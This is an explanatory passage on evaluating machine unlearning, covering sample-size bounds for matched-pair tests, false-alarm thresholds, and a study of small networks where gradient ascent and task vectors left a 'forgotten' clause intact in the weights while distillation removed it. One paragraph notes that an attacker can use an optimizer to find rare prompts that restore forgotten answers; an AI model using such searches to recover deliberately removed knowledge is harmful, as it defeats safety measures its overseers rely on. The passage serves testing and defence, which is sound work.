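A tester can try only some of the possible sentences. Suppose a share $p$ of all pairs would show retained knowledge, and the tester draws $n$ pairs at random. The probability of finding no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 pairs produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs without a failure. These figures assume that the pairs are independent. If the 300 pairs concern only 30 people, with ten wordings for each, they may provide little more information than 30 independent pairs, which would give a limit of about 10%.

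The tester must also decide in advance what counts as a failure. If a pair fails whenever its separation exceeds that of 95% of pairs in the never-trained model, the never-trained model will fail on about 15 of 300 pairs. A higher threshold reduces these false alarms but misses weaker traces of knowledge.

Even a perfect score doesn't rule out rare inputs that trigger the knowledge. If one prompt in a million restores a forgotten answer, 300 random prompts have about a 0.03% chance of including one. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and may use an optimizer to search for such prompts. The 1% limit therefore applies only to ordinary sentences of the kind the tester sampled, not to prompts found by a deliberate search.

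### Trying the test where the answer is known

Researchers should try such a test on networks whose knowledge they can read directly before relying on it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on logical formulas. One example formula has 16 true-or-false variables in four groups of four, called clauses. The network should answer yes if all the variables in at least one clause are true. A person can see from the first layer's weights which clauses the network has learned, so each clause can stand in for a fact.

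The researchers made networks forget one clause and keep the others. A *task vector* is the change in weights from training a model to strengthen some knowledge, and subtracting it is meant to weaken that knowledge. Distillation trained a student network only on the clauses to be kept. The researchers then trained the networks further and counted the epochs until the networks recognized at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied the forgotten clause.

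| Method | Difference from the old clause weights | Epochs to recover, trained on the forgotten clause | Epochs to recover, trained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 0.99–1.01 | 17 | None recovered |

The difference is one minus the cosine, so 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. The recovery times are medians, and training stopped after 60 epochs. Gradient ascent and task vectors left the clause almost unchanged in the weights even though the network no longer recognized it.

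Kodama and colleagues also measured how weights moved when the forgotten clause came back. On average, more than 90% of the movement was parallel to the change made by unlearning. A random direction in four dimensions, one for each variable in a clause, would average about 42%. Training on other clauses therefore tended to reverse the unlearning rather than disturb it at random.

In these networks, one input in a matched pair would satisfy the forgotten clause. The other would be the same input, except that one of the clause's variables swaps values with a variable outside the clause, which keeps the number of true variables the same. The reference would be a network trained on the other three clauses. A sound test should find retained knowledge after unlearning by gradient ascent or a task vector. After distillation, its result should match whatever the researchers can read in the new weights.

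Sixteen variables allow only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ inputs, so a researcher could check every one. Doing so would show how often a sample of 300 pairs misses a rare trigger, and whether any inputs have exactly the same hidden state. A test that gave the wrong answer on these small networks would need fixing before anyone used it on a language model, though success would not guarantee that it works on a transformer, which has many more layers and uses attention.
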